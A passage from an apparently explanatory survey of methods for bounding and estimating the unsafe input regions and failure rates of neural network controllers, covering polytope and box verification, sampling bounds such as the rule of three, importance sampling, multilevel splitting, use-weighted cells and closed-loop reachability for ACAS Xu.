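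One pair of polytopes usually fits poorly, so the method splits the input space and computes a new pair for each part. It next splits whichever part seems to have the largest gap between its polytope and the true region, judging by a random sample of points. It can split in two ways:

- **On an input.** The method halves the range of one input. It tries each input in turn and keeps the cut that most improves the estimated volume. This works well with few inputs, but halving every input of a network with d inputs creates 2^d parts.
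- **On a hidden unit.** The method separates the inputs that switch one ReLU on from those that switch it off. The unit is then exactly linear in each part and needs no bounds. Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, need this kind of split.

The method also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to increase the polytopes' volume. The polytopes are valid at every stage, so an engineer can stop whenever the fit is good enough.

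Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP on the parking task with an exact method and with Invprop, an earlier approximation method by Kotha and colleagues. The ranges cover the four lots.

| Method | Time for inner polytopes | Share of true region inside them | Time for outer polytopes | Outer volume beyond the true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3,111–3,207 s in total | 100% | – | 0% |
| Invprop | 2.2–2.6 s | 89.5–92.1% | 0.8–0.9 s | 4.3–8.3% |
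| PREMAP | 1.1–1.2 s | 92.2–95.7% | 1.0–1.3 s | 6.1–9.8% |

PREMAP was better than Invprop at inner polytopes for every lot, while Invprop was faster and tighter for outer ones. Both methods lose a few percent of the volume but finish over a thousand times faster than the exact method. The comparison used a tiny network, though, with two inputs and 20 hidden units.

Two measures describe how well an estimated region matches the true one. Coverage is the share of the true region that the estimate includes, and purity is the share of the estimate that lies in the true region. PREMAP's inner polytopes have 100% purity and 92% to 96% coverage, while its outer polytopes have 100% coverage and 91% to 94% purity. An engineer who wants to block every unsafe input needs outer polytopes around the unsafe region, and at this purity 6% to 9% of the blocked volume would be safe. To prove that a violation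 rate is low, the engineer needs inner polytopes for the inputs that produce safe outputs. If these fill 90% of the property's input set, the violation rate is at most 10%.

The polytopes are proven to lie inside or around the region, but the researchers estimate these percentages from random points because calculating the exact volumes takes a lot of computation.

### Bounds on the probability of a violation

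The failure rate per decision, F, depends on the operating distribution, so even a proven violation rate is not the same as F. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes proven bounds on the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution.

They divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. If the inputs are independent, the probability that an input lands in a box is the product of the probabilities that each coordinate falls within its range, and standard formulas give these directly. If the inputs are correlated, the method first changes the axes so that they become independent. A verifier called CROWN then tries to prove each box wholly safe or wholly unsafe, which gives

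total probability of the unsafe boxes ≤ F ≤ 1 − total probability of the safe boxes

The difference between the two sides is the probability of the boxes that remain undecided. To shrink it quickly, the method repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability and chooses new cuts in four steps:

1. It runs the network on a sample of points from the box.
2. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe points, it draws more and favours those whose outputs are close to the border between safe and unsafe.
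3. It fits a regression tree, a series of cuts on single inputs that separates the safe points from the unsafe ones as well as it can.
4. It passes the resulting smaller boxes to CROWN.

The samples affect only where the cuts fall. A bad sample wastes time, but it can't make the bounds wrong, because a box counts towards them only after CROWN has proved its status.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only on ReLU networks. They used nine ACAS Xu networks and a controller for landing a rocket stage. The controller receives nine inputs, including position, speed, tilt and its own previous commands. The rocket properties require it to counter a tilt that is already growing.

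| Benchmark | Inputs | Undecided probability, new method | Undecided probability, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 1.5–7.6% | 4.6–12.0% |
| Four rocket lander tests | 9 | 7.9–65.1% | 35.7–83.2% |

The new method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes on ACAS Xu with parallel computing. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, finished none of the nine networks within two hours.

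For one of these networks, the new method bounds the probability of a violation between about 2.8% and 7.7%, and ProbStar bounds it between about 3.05% and 8.6%. If both tools are sound, the true probability lies where the intervals overlap, between about 3.05% and 7.7%. For another network, the new method's interval runs from zero to 1.5% (one violation in every 66 decisions). This interval is too wide to confirm a target such as one failure per million decisions.

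Loose bounds can still show which of two models is safer. Li and colleagues also tested networks that were trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks but use tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. The ACAS Xu network with a violation rate of at least 2.8% has an imitation with a rate of at most 1.35%. If both tests used the same property and distribution, the imitation is safer under that distribution, even though neither rate is known exactly.

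Much of the undecided probability comes from stopping early. In the comparison with ProbStar, the researchers dropped boxes with a probability below 0.00001 for ACAS Xu and below 0.001 for the rocket lander, so at least 650 small boxes must have remained undecided in the worst rocket test. More splitting would narrow the bounds, and in theory the method can reach any chosen precision. But the number of boxes can grow very rapidly as inputs are added, which the researchers list as a weakness.

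### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after retraining. It also applies only to the property as somebody encoded it. Katz and colleagues' property about a distant, slow intruder forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst advice. Li and colleagues describe the same property, P2, as forbidding it from being the best, so a network would violate their version by telling a pilot that a distant aircraft poses no conflict. A verifier can check either version, so the meaning of the percentages depends on which one the code contained.

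Verifiers can also give conflicting results. Katz and colleagues reported that 35 of 36 networks violated this property, but Marzari and colleagues ran a verifier that found no violation in two of the 36. At least one network therefore has a proof of safety in one paper and a reported violation in the other. A reported counterexample can be checked quickly by running it through the network, but an UNSAT result has no such simple check.

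Bounds on probability also depend on an assumed input distribution. A Gaussian may describe sensor noise around one known situation fairly well, but it is little help in estimating how often aircraft meet head-on. If the distribution is wrong, even a correct calculation can give the wrong failure rate. A proof about single decisions also does not establish where the machine ends up after a series of them. That requires verifying the controller together with the machine's dynamics.

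The number of inputs limits what engineers can prove about perception models. Proofs about images usually cover only a small box around one image, leaving nearly all of the input space unexamined. In any domain, a verifier can account only for harm that the specified property describes.

### Grading the unsafe outputs

A property can carry a little more information about harm if it distinguishes bad outputs from worse ones. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the single safe set with a hierarchy in which an output is safe, "abstract safe" (wrong but tolerable) or unsafe. For example, a robot that reads road signs might mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. This error is tolerable because both belong to a group of critical signs, and the robot could slow down and stop for any sign in the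 group. A 50 mph limit sign is outside the group, so mistaking a stop sign for one is unsafe.

The method computes a range for each output score and lists the outputs that could win. It removes any output whose highest possible score is below another's lowest. In one example with five outputs, the ranges are

| Output | Range of scores | Status set by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 7.4 | Tolerable |
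| 2 | 3.5 to 15.5 | Safe |
| 3 | 3.4 to 6.7 | Safe |
| 4 | −11 to −0.5 | Unsafe |
| 5 | 3.2 to 18.2 | Safe |

Output 4 can never win, because output 2 always scores at least 3.5. Output 1 might win, so an ordinary verifier would have to start splitting to check. The graded method can stop at once with the verdict "abstract safe". The worst case remains NP-complete, but less precise verdicts often require less splitting.

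Marzari and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that follows a person indoors. In one situation the person walks towards the robot, which should back away quickly without turning. Backing away slowly while turning counts as tolerable. The researchers disturbed the robot's camera images with a patch of bright light, small changes to every input, or dead pixels. The robot's action stayed tolerable under the first two disturbances but became unsafe with the dead pixels. Ordinary verification would have classed all three cases as unsafe. The tool used in this experiment gives probabilistic guarantees, so these results are weaker than full proofs.

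They also verified a CIFAR-10 image classifier on 50 cases for each of two sizes of pixel change, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The strictest rule requires the network to predict the exact class. A looser rule allows confusion within groups such as mammals or land vehicles, and the loosest requires only that the network tell animals from vehicles.

| Largest change per pixel | Rule | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timed out |
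|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Exact class | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Groups | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | Animal or vehicle | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | Exact class | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | Groups | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At the larger change, the loosest rule cuts the unsafe verdicts from 11 to 1 and the timeouts from 12 to 4, while the number of fully safe cases stays at 27. The network is the same in all three rows, so the unsafe region shrank only because the analyst redefined it. This is reasonable if the tolerated errors are less harmful, and Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy depends on the analyst's judgement. Their hierarchy puts horses in both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a horse for a car counts as a tolerated error.

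## Estimating the region by sampling

Running a network on one input takes a tiny fraction of a second, so an engineer can test millions of random inputs and count the unsafe outputs. The count can't prove that an unsafe region is empty, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how many input variables the network has, whereas exact methods become impractical when there are many. Random sampling is slow to find rare failures, and the techniques that find them faster can miss an entire unsafe region.

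### Plain Monte Carlo and the rule of three

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws N independent inputs, runs the model on each and counts the number k that break the property. The estimate is k/N. If the draws are uniform over the property's input set, this estimates the violation rate V. If they come from the operating distribution, it estimates the failure rate per decision, F. Once k is above ten or so, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

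k/N ± 1.96 √[(k/N)(1 − k/N)/N]

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues ran a million random inputs through ACAS Xu network 2_1 to check the property about a distant, slow intruder. The outputs were safe for 99.25% of the inputs, so the violation rate is about 0.75%, with an interval from 0.733% to 0.767%. The run took 0.6 seconds, while the exact counter had produced no answer in 24 hours.

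The relative standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, this takes about 100 million draws.

If no failures occur, the formula gives an interval of zero width around zero, which is wrong. A model with failure rate F has no failures in N draws with probability (1 − F)^N, which falls to 5% when F is about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Engineers call this the rule of three. For example, three million draws without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

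The rule assumes that the draws are independent, that they come from the distribution of interest, and that any failure would be noticed. Retraining the model also resets the count.

Such sample sizes are hard to reach when each draw is a full run of a machine. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one at-fault crash would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the maker would need about 300 million crash-free miles to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one per 100 million miles. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. A typical controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required over 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used.

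Plain sampling is also a poor way to choose between good models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid controllers saved at different points in training. 36 of them never fell during the evaluation, so plain sampling could not rank those 36. Using a more efficient sampling method, the researchers picked a controller that was over three times as reliable.

### Testing a box of inputs

A violation rate gives the size of the unsafe region but not its location, which engineers need to retrain on the region or block it. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) describes RF-ProVe, which represents the region as a set of boxes and tests each box by sampling.

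Suppose an engineer draws n uniform inputs from a box and all of them are unsafe. If less than a fraction R of the box were unsafe, the probability of this result would be below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to a small error probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, n is 458.2, so 459 unsafe draws out of 459 support the claim that at least 99% of the box is unsafe. The argument doesn't require knowing the network's structure. It comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks's 1942 work on tolerance limits, which predict what share of future measurements will fall within the range of a past sample. The rule of three is the same formula with safe and unsafe exchanged. With R = 0.999999 and δ = 0.05, n is just under three million.

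Testing random boxes would waste most of the effort, so RF-ProVe uses decision trees to propose them. It works as follows when the target is the unsafe region:

1. It draws 20,000 uniform inputs and labels each one safe or unsafe by running the network.
2. It trains many decision trees, each on a different random selection of these points. A tree cuts the input space on one input at a time, choosing cuts that separate safe points from unsafe ones. After at most five levels of cuts, each end of the tree is a box.
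3. It takes the boxes that contain only unsafe points as candidates.
4. It draws n fresh inputs from each candidate and discards the box if any of them is safe.
5. It estimates the coverage of the remaining boxes from another random sample, and stops when this reaches the target.

The fresh draws are essential because the tree chose each box for having only unsafe training points, which can easily happen by chance when a box contains few points. When Marzari and colleagues skipped the fresh draws on a simulated moon-landing task, RF-ProVe returned 190 boxes, and 3.54% of their contents didn't belong. With the fresh draws, it returned 42 boxes with an error of 0.3% and almost the same coverage. The method still accepts a box without fresh draws if the box already contains n training points of the right kind. The formula doesn't strictly apply to such a box, since those points also helped to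 choose it.

The researchers compared RF-ProVe with two other methods on Dubinsrejoin, a simulated aerospace control task. PREMAP produces proven polytopes, and ε-ProVe is an earlier sampling method. Each method had to cover 90% of the set of inputs that lead to a particular action.

| Method | Boxes or polytopes | Coverage | Share that doesn't belong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
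| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

ε-ProVe ran into memory limits before reaching the target. RF-ProVe covered the most with the fewest boxes, at the cost of a small error that PREMAP does not allow.

### Confidence in every box at once

RF-ProVe's tests used R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 draws per box. A box that is slightly too impure then has almost a 0.1% chance of passing. If a forest proposed 1,024 such boxes, about one would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence in all the boxes together can divide δ by the number of boxes tested. For 1,024 boxes, this only doubles the draws per box, to 2,761, because the number of draws depends on the logarithm of δ.

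Marzari and colleagues give a total of under 1.5 million draws for 1,024 boxes. That total matches 1,379 draws per box with no correction for the number of boxes, so the stated confidence applies to each box separately. The errors they measured were still below the 0.5% limit.

ε-ProVe does make this correction. It normally encloses the safe region, although it can equally enclose the unsafe one. It starts with the property's whole input set as a single box, draws n inputs from it and records the lowest and highest output, with the output defined so that negative values are unsafe. If the lowest is zero or above, the method accepts the box as safe. If the highest is negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests both parts, continuing until the boxes reach a minimum size. Sampling is faster than computing a verifier's enclosure, but the sampled range is usually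 too narrow, so some unsafe inputs can end up in boxes that the method has accepted.

For m boxes and a total confidence α, ε-ProVe requires

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With R = 0.995 and α = 99.9%, n is about 3,200 for 10,000 boxes. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. On a random network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find safe boxes covering 78.5% of the space. The exact counter took hours and found that 79.1% was safe. On ACAS Xu network 2_1, ε-ProVe needed 2,462 boxes to cover 97.47% of the input set, while plain sampling estimated that 99.25% was safe. If up to 0.5% of each box is unsafe, the violation rate is at most 3.0%. Plain sampling measures this rate far more precisely, but ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are.

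Even a correct guarantee of this kind bounds only the unsafe share of the box's volume. Region B in the first section filled 0.01% of the input space but received 0.5% of the inputs in use. If B lay inside a box that spanned nearly the whole space, 3,500 uniform draws would miss it 70% of the time. The box would then pass as at least 99.5% safe, which is true by volume, but the model would still make 5,000 unsafe decisions per million inputs. Drawing the test inputs from the operating distribution within the box would instead bound the unsafe share of the inputs the model receives there in use.

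### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, from the paper that introduced #DNN-Verification, combines sampling with the exact counter. It repeatedly discards part of the input space at random until the remainder, called a leaf, is small enough to count exactly. It then scales the count back up. Each cut has three steps:

1. The method samples unsafe inputs from the current box.
2. It finds their median along one input and cuts the box there, so that each side has about half of the unsafe inputs.
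3. It keeps one side, chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss.

After s cuts, the method counts the unsafe inputs in the leaf exactly, multiplies the count by 2^s, and divides by the number of points in the original box.

For example, the model with eight input values in the previous section was unsafe on 6, 7 and 8, a violation rate of 37.5%. The median unsafe value is 7, so the cut separates 1 to 7 from 8. The first side contains two unsafe values and gives an estimate of 2 × 2/8 = 50%. The second contains one and gives 2 × 1/8 = 25%. Each side is equally likely to be chosen, so the estimates average 37.5%, which is the true rate.

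The estimate is correct on average wherever the cuts fall. Each unsafe input is kept at each coin toss with probability 1/2, so it remains after all s tosses with probability 2^(−s). The expected number of unsafe inputs in the leaf is therefore the true total times 2^(−s), and multiplying by 2^s recovers the total. Bad cuts only make individual estimates more variable.

To turn the estimate into a lower bound, Marzari and colleagues shrink it slightly by a factor 2^(−β), so that its average is 2^(−β)V. They then use Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. The shrunken estimate therefore exceeds V with a probability of at most

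2^(−β)V / V = 2^(−β)

With β = 0.02, this is 98.6%, a very weak guarantee. But the method repeats the whole process t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are too high. The probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). With t = 350, it is 2^(−7), or 0.8%.

The method gets an upper bound by running the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtracting the result from 100%. Each bound has at most a 0.8% chance of failing, so by this argument both hold with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly below the 99% in the paper.

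The choice of parameters involves a tradeoff between precision and computing time. On a two-input network with an exact violation rate of 55.22%, the settings above gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and only five repetitions, the calculation took 32 seconds, but the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%.

On ACAS Xu, Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate the property about a distant, slow intruder. For network 2_7, the interval for the violating share of the input set is 2.35% to 5.22%, which took four hours to calculate. The intervals for the 34 networks are 2.83 percentage points wide on average. One of the 34, network 3_3, has an interval of 0% to 2.54%, but it is one of the two networks that the researchers' separate verifier run found free of violations.

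The method can't distinguish well between a small unsafe region and an empty one. For a network with no violations, each estimate of the safe share averages 98.6%. The lowest of 350 estimates can't average more than that, so the upper bound on the violation rate averages at least 1.4%, even though the true rate is zero. For five networks that all satisfy the head-on property, CountingProVe gave upper bounds between 2.26% and 2.88%.

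For network 2_1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%. The million plain samples took 0.6 seconds on a different computer, and their interval at 99% confidence is about 0.73% to 0.77%. Both intervals have a small probability of being wrong, so the longer calculation gave no extra certainty. For violation rates near 1%, plain sampling is the better choice for an engineer who only needs the size of the region.

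### Importance sampling

When failures are much rarer, almost every draw in plain sampling misses them. Importance sampling draws more often from places where failures seem likely and gives each failure found there a smaller weight. If p is the operating distribution and q is the sampling distribution, a failure at input x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The weighted average is still correct, provided that every input that might fail can be drawn from q.

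Suppose one input in 10,000 in use falls in a suspect part of the space, and 1% of the inputs there are unsafe. This part contributes one failure per million inputs. Ten thousand plain draws would probably find none. An engineer could instead take half of the 10,000 draws from the suspect part, where they would be expected to produce 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

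50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

Plain sampling would need about 50 million draws to find as many failures.

This requires knowing where failures are likely. Uesato and colleagues train a second network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The finished controller fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they use failures from earlier in its training, when it fell or crashed more often. They draw starting conditions from the usual distribution and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They prove that this is the most efficient choice if the predictions are correct. Wrong predictions make the estimate noisier but don't change its average, as long as none of them is zero.

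They tested this on the humanoid and on a driving simulator in which any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The first two rows of the table are medians for five controllers. The last two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
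| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the work needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but the work needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. A search can keep finding the same kind of failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind.

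Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that reran the starting conditions of every failure seen in training. For one humanoid controller, this search found no failures, although the controller still failed from other starting conditions. An engineer who retrains a model on known failures and then tests only those failures could likewise miss the ones that remain.

If the predictor is wrong, sampling can also miss an unsafe region. In the example above, suppose a second unsafe region elsewhere causes ten failures per million inputs, so the true rate is 11 per million. The other 5,000 draws, which cover the rest of the space as it occurs in use, miss this region 95% of the time, and the estimate is then about one per million, 11 times too low. If one draw does hit the region, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 201 per million. The average over many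 repetitions is correct, but an engineer who runs the method once will most likely get a figure that looks precise and is far too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They argue that a predictor trained on weaker controllers usually overestimates failure, and that plain sampling with a realistic number of samples would often find no failures at all. They suggest running plain and guided sampling side by side, which at most doubles the computation, and using the plain estimate if it finds at least several failures. In the example, running both would help only if the plain sample were large enough to find the second region.

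### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure through a series of less rare events. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to neural networks. Each input gets a score for how close the network's output is to violating the required property, and a score of zero or above is a violation. The method draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the cut-off, which is the lowest score among the 1,000 inputs kept. The resulting inputs are a sample from the top tenth of the distribution. The method repeats the selection and random steps on each new sample until the cut-off reaches zero. If this takes six stages and each keeps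 a tenth of the inputs, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

In the main experiment, each copy took 1,000 steps per stage, so a stage needed about ten million runs of the network. At one violation per million inputs, splitting needs six stages, or about 60 million runs, and plain sampling would find about 60 violations in the same number of runs. Splitting has the advantage at lower rates. At one violation per trillion inputs, it needs 12 stages, or about 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need 60 trillion runs to find 60 violations.

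Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of the 172. By the rule of three, the violation rates for those eight are probably below about three in ten billion.

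They also measured the robustness of a digit classifier while training it to resist small changes to its images. The training used changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For changes of up to 0.2, the share that caused a wrong label fell during training, but for changes of up to 0.3, it began to rise after about 20 rounds. Whether the unsafe region shrank or grew therefore depended on which set of inputs they used to measure it.

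Splitting can also miss a separate region. Suppose again that one region causes one failure per million inputs and another causes ten, and that scores are low all around the second region. The first 10,000 draws have a 90% chance of missing the second region. If they do, the method discards the draws near it because their scores are low. Copies near the first region can't reach the second later, because they move in small steps and would have to pass through inputs whose scores are rejected. The estimate is again about one failure per million, when the true rate is 11.

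Repeating the calculation may not reveal the mistake, because about nine runs in ten would miss the same region and agree with one another. Webb and colleagues report very little variation across 30 runs and close agreement with plain sampling. The agreement with plain sampling is better evidence than the low variation, but they could check it only for properties violated often enough for plain sampling to work. In theory the method is unbiased if the moved copies are a perfect sample at each stage, but they acknowledge that a limited number of steps does not achieve this. The method also stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a chosen limit. They note that it may therefore be unsuitable against an attacker.

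One way to avoid missing a region is to combine sampling with proof. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose first computing an enclosure that contains every input that could break the property, then using importance sampling to correct for the safe inputs it also contains. If the enclosure receives 0.1% of inputs in use and 2% of the draws inside it are unsafe, the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 per million. For a large network, though, the enclosure may include almost the whole input space, and then sampling inside it is little better than plain sampling.

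Other methods concentrate on the border between safe and unsafe inputs. Zhu and Estep (2026), in *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method*, do this for computer models of physical systems, where one run can take a great deal of computation. Their method estimates how far each tested point is from the border and draws a sphere of that radius around it. It spaces the points so that the spheres do not overlap, which places more and more tests close to the border. It then fits a set of flat pieces to the border and uses them to classify further points without running the model. If the method overestimates a distance, a small failure region could lie inside the sphere and go untested. Their chemical reaction example has a failure probability of about 30%, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works when failures are rare.

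### Cells weighted by use

All these methods need an operating distribution if the result is to be a failure rate. Cell-based reliability models estimate it separately from the behaviour of the network. Xingyu Zhao and co-authors have developed models of this kind for neural networks. The engineer divides the input space into cells and estimates two numbers for each: wᵢ, the share of inputs in use that fall in the cell, and eᵢ, the model's error rate inside it. The failure rate is

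F = Σ wᵢeᵢ

The shares come from records of use, and the error rates can come from any of the sampling methods above. For example, a camera system might have three cells.

| Cell | Share of use | Errors per million inputs in the cell | Contribution to F, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Clear night | 9.9% | 100 | 9.9 |
| Snow at night | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100% | – | 38.9 |

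Snow at night accounts for half of the failures but only a thousandth of the use, so random testing under the operating distribution would place only one test in a thousand there. With separate cells, the engineer can test these scenes as often as necessary and still weight their error rate by their share of use. If the system later moves to a snowier area, the engineer can update the shares and keep the error rates, as long as the scenes within each cell stay similar.

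The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how the engineer chooses the cells. If inputs in use concentrate in one part of a cell, uniform tests across the cell can give the wrong error rate, as with region B. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but their number grows with the number of input variables as quickly as the size of the grids in the previous section. For images, the engineer therefore has to define the cells by simpler properties, such as weather and time of day, or cover only the neighbourhoods of recorded images.

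Errors in the estimated shares of use cause errors in the estimated failure rate. If snow at night makes up 1% of use and clear nights 9%, the failure rate is 218 per million, more than five times the estimate, even though the network and its error rates are the same. The estimate of F is off by at most the total share of use assigned to the wrong cells, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. Here that is 0.9% × 19,990 per million, or about 180 per million.

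Records of use are least reliable for rare cells. Among 10,000 recorded inputs, the engineer would expect about ten from a cell with a 0.1% share, with a standard error of about three. By the rule of three, a type of scene that never appeared in those records could still make up 0.03% of use. If the model fails on every such scene, this adds 300 failures per million inputs.

A wrong distribution can also reverse a decision about retraining. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate in snow at night from 20,000 to 5,000 per million but doubles the rate on clear days from 10 to 20. With the shares in the table, the overall failure rate falls from 38.9 to 32.9 per million. If snow at night is only 0.02% of use, with clear nights making up the difference, the overall rate rises from 23.0 to 29.0.

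## From a bad decision to a system failure

Whether an unsafe decision leads to a crash depends on what the machine does next. Engineers therefore analyse how the closed loop (the controller, the machine it steers and the environment) behaves over time.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at v = 10 metres per second and can brake at B = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2B) = 10 metres to stop. Once a second, the controller either holds the speed or brakes until the car stops. Holding the speed for a second uses up another 10 metres, so the right rule is to brake whenever the wall is nearer than 20 metres.

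This controller brakes only when the wall is nearer than 15 metres:

| Distance at a decision | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | Brakes | Hits the wall |
| 10–15 m | Brakes | Stops in time |
| 15–20 m | Holds speed, breaking the rule | Hits the wall |
| 20–25 m | Holds speed | Stops in time |
| 25–30 m | Holds speed | Hits the wall |

The last two rows repeat every 10 metres further out. The controller breaks the 20-metre rule at 5% of distances up to 100 metres. But if the starting distances are spread evenly, half of all approaches from beyond 20 metres end in a crash, because the car moves 10 metres between decisions and has an even chance of landing in the 5-metre band where the controller errs. If the rule were "brake when nearer than 15 metres", the violation rate would be zero, but the car would crash just as often.

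If the same controller decides ten times a second, the car moves only one metre between decisions, so it starts to brake 14 to 15 metres from the wall and always stops in time. The controller still violates the 20-metre rule on 5% of distances, but its crash rate falls from 50% to zero.

### Reachability forwards and backwards

Forward reachability starts from a set of states and computes every state the system can reach from them. Suppose the car with the controller that decides once a second is 22 to 23 metres from the wall, moving at 9 to 10 metres per second. After one second it is 12 to 14 metres away, so it brakes, and it stops 2 to 5.9 metres short of the wall. This one calculation proves that every starting state in the set is safe.

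Backward reachability starts from the crash and computes which states lead to it. At 10 metres per second, the car crashes if it is under 10 metres from the wall when the controller makes a decision. One second earlier it was under 20 metres away, and the controller held its speed only if the distance was at least 15 metres, which gives the band from 15 to 20 metres. Going back another second gives 25 to 30 metres, then 35 to 40, and so on. The controller makes its mistake in the 15 to 20 metre band. In the bands further out, holding the speed is a good decision, but the car is on course to enter that band.

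The car and its controller form a piecewise-affine system, meaning that the state space divides into pieces and a single linear formula gives the next state within each piece. A machine with linear dynamics and a ReLU network steering it also form one. Linear formulas turn flat-sided sets into flat-sided sets, so a computer can track each set exactly. But a set that straddles two pieces splits in two, and if every set does so at each step, there are about a million sets after 20 steps.

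Tools therefore often group states into larger cells or enclose several sets in one, which leaves some states undecided. For example, if a tool treats the distances from 20 to 30 metres as one cell, the car may be anywhere from 10 to 20 metres away a second later. Some of those positions are safe and others are not, so the tool can't classify the cell. Splitting it at 25 metres lets the tool classify each half. In general, the analysis divides the state space into states proven safe, states proven to lead to a crash, and undecided states that need finer cells.

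### Collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop

ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The Reluplex proofs covered single advisories and did not show whether an aircraft that follows them avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) tested this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* by working backwards from collisions.

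The analysis uses assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Under these assumptions, the aircraft's motion over one second follows a fixed linear formula for each advisory, which a computer can reverse exactly.

The remaining difficulty is finding out which advisory the network would give across a whole set of states. Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before they reach the network, so they only need to run it on a finite number of inputs. The procedure is as follows:

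1. Divide the collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200, each with a particular last advisory.
2. Move a set back by one second under that advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in the earlier set, and keep only those where the network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the original set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.
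5. If the search reaches such a starting state, replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If no collision occurs, refine the grid and try again.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the slower aircraft, at 114 feet per second, had already left the intruder's path. The networks gave 47 weak right turns in a row, one per second, which turned the slower aircraft by about 70 degrees, back towards that path. Further right turns followed, and the two passed within 254 feet of each other, a collision that would not have happened without the system.

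In another case, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passed directly behind. The input for the direction to the intruder jumps there from −180 to 180 degrees, although both values represent the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. If they are right, the engineers created this unsafe region through their choice of coordinates.

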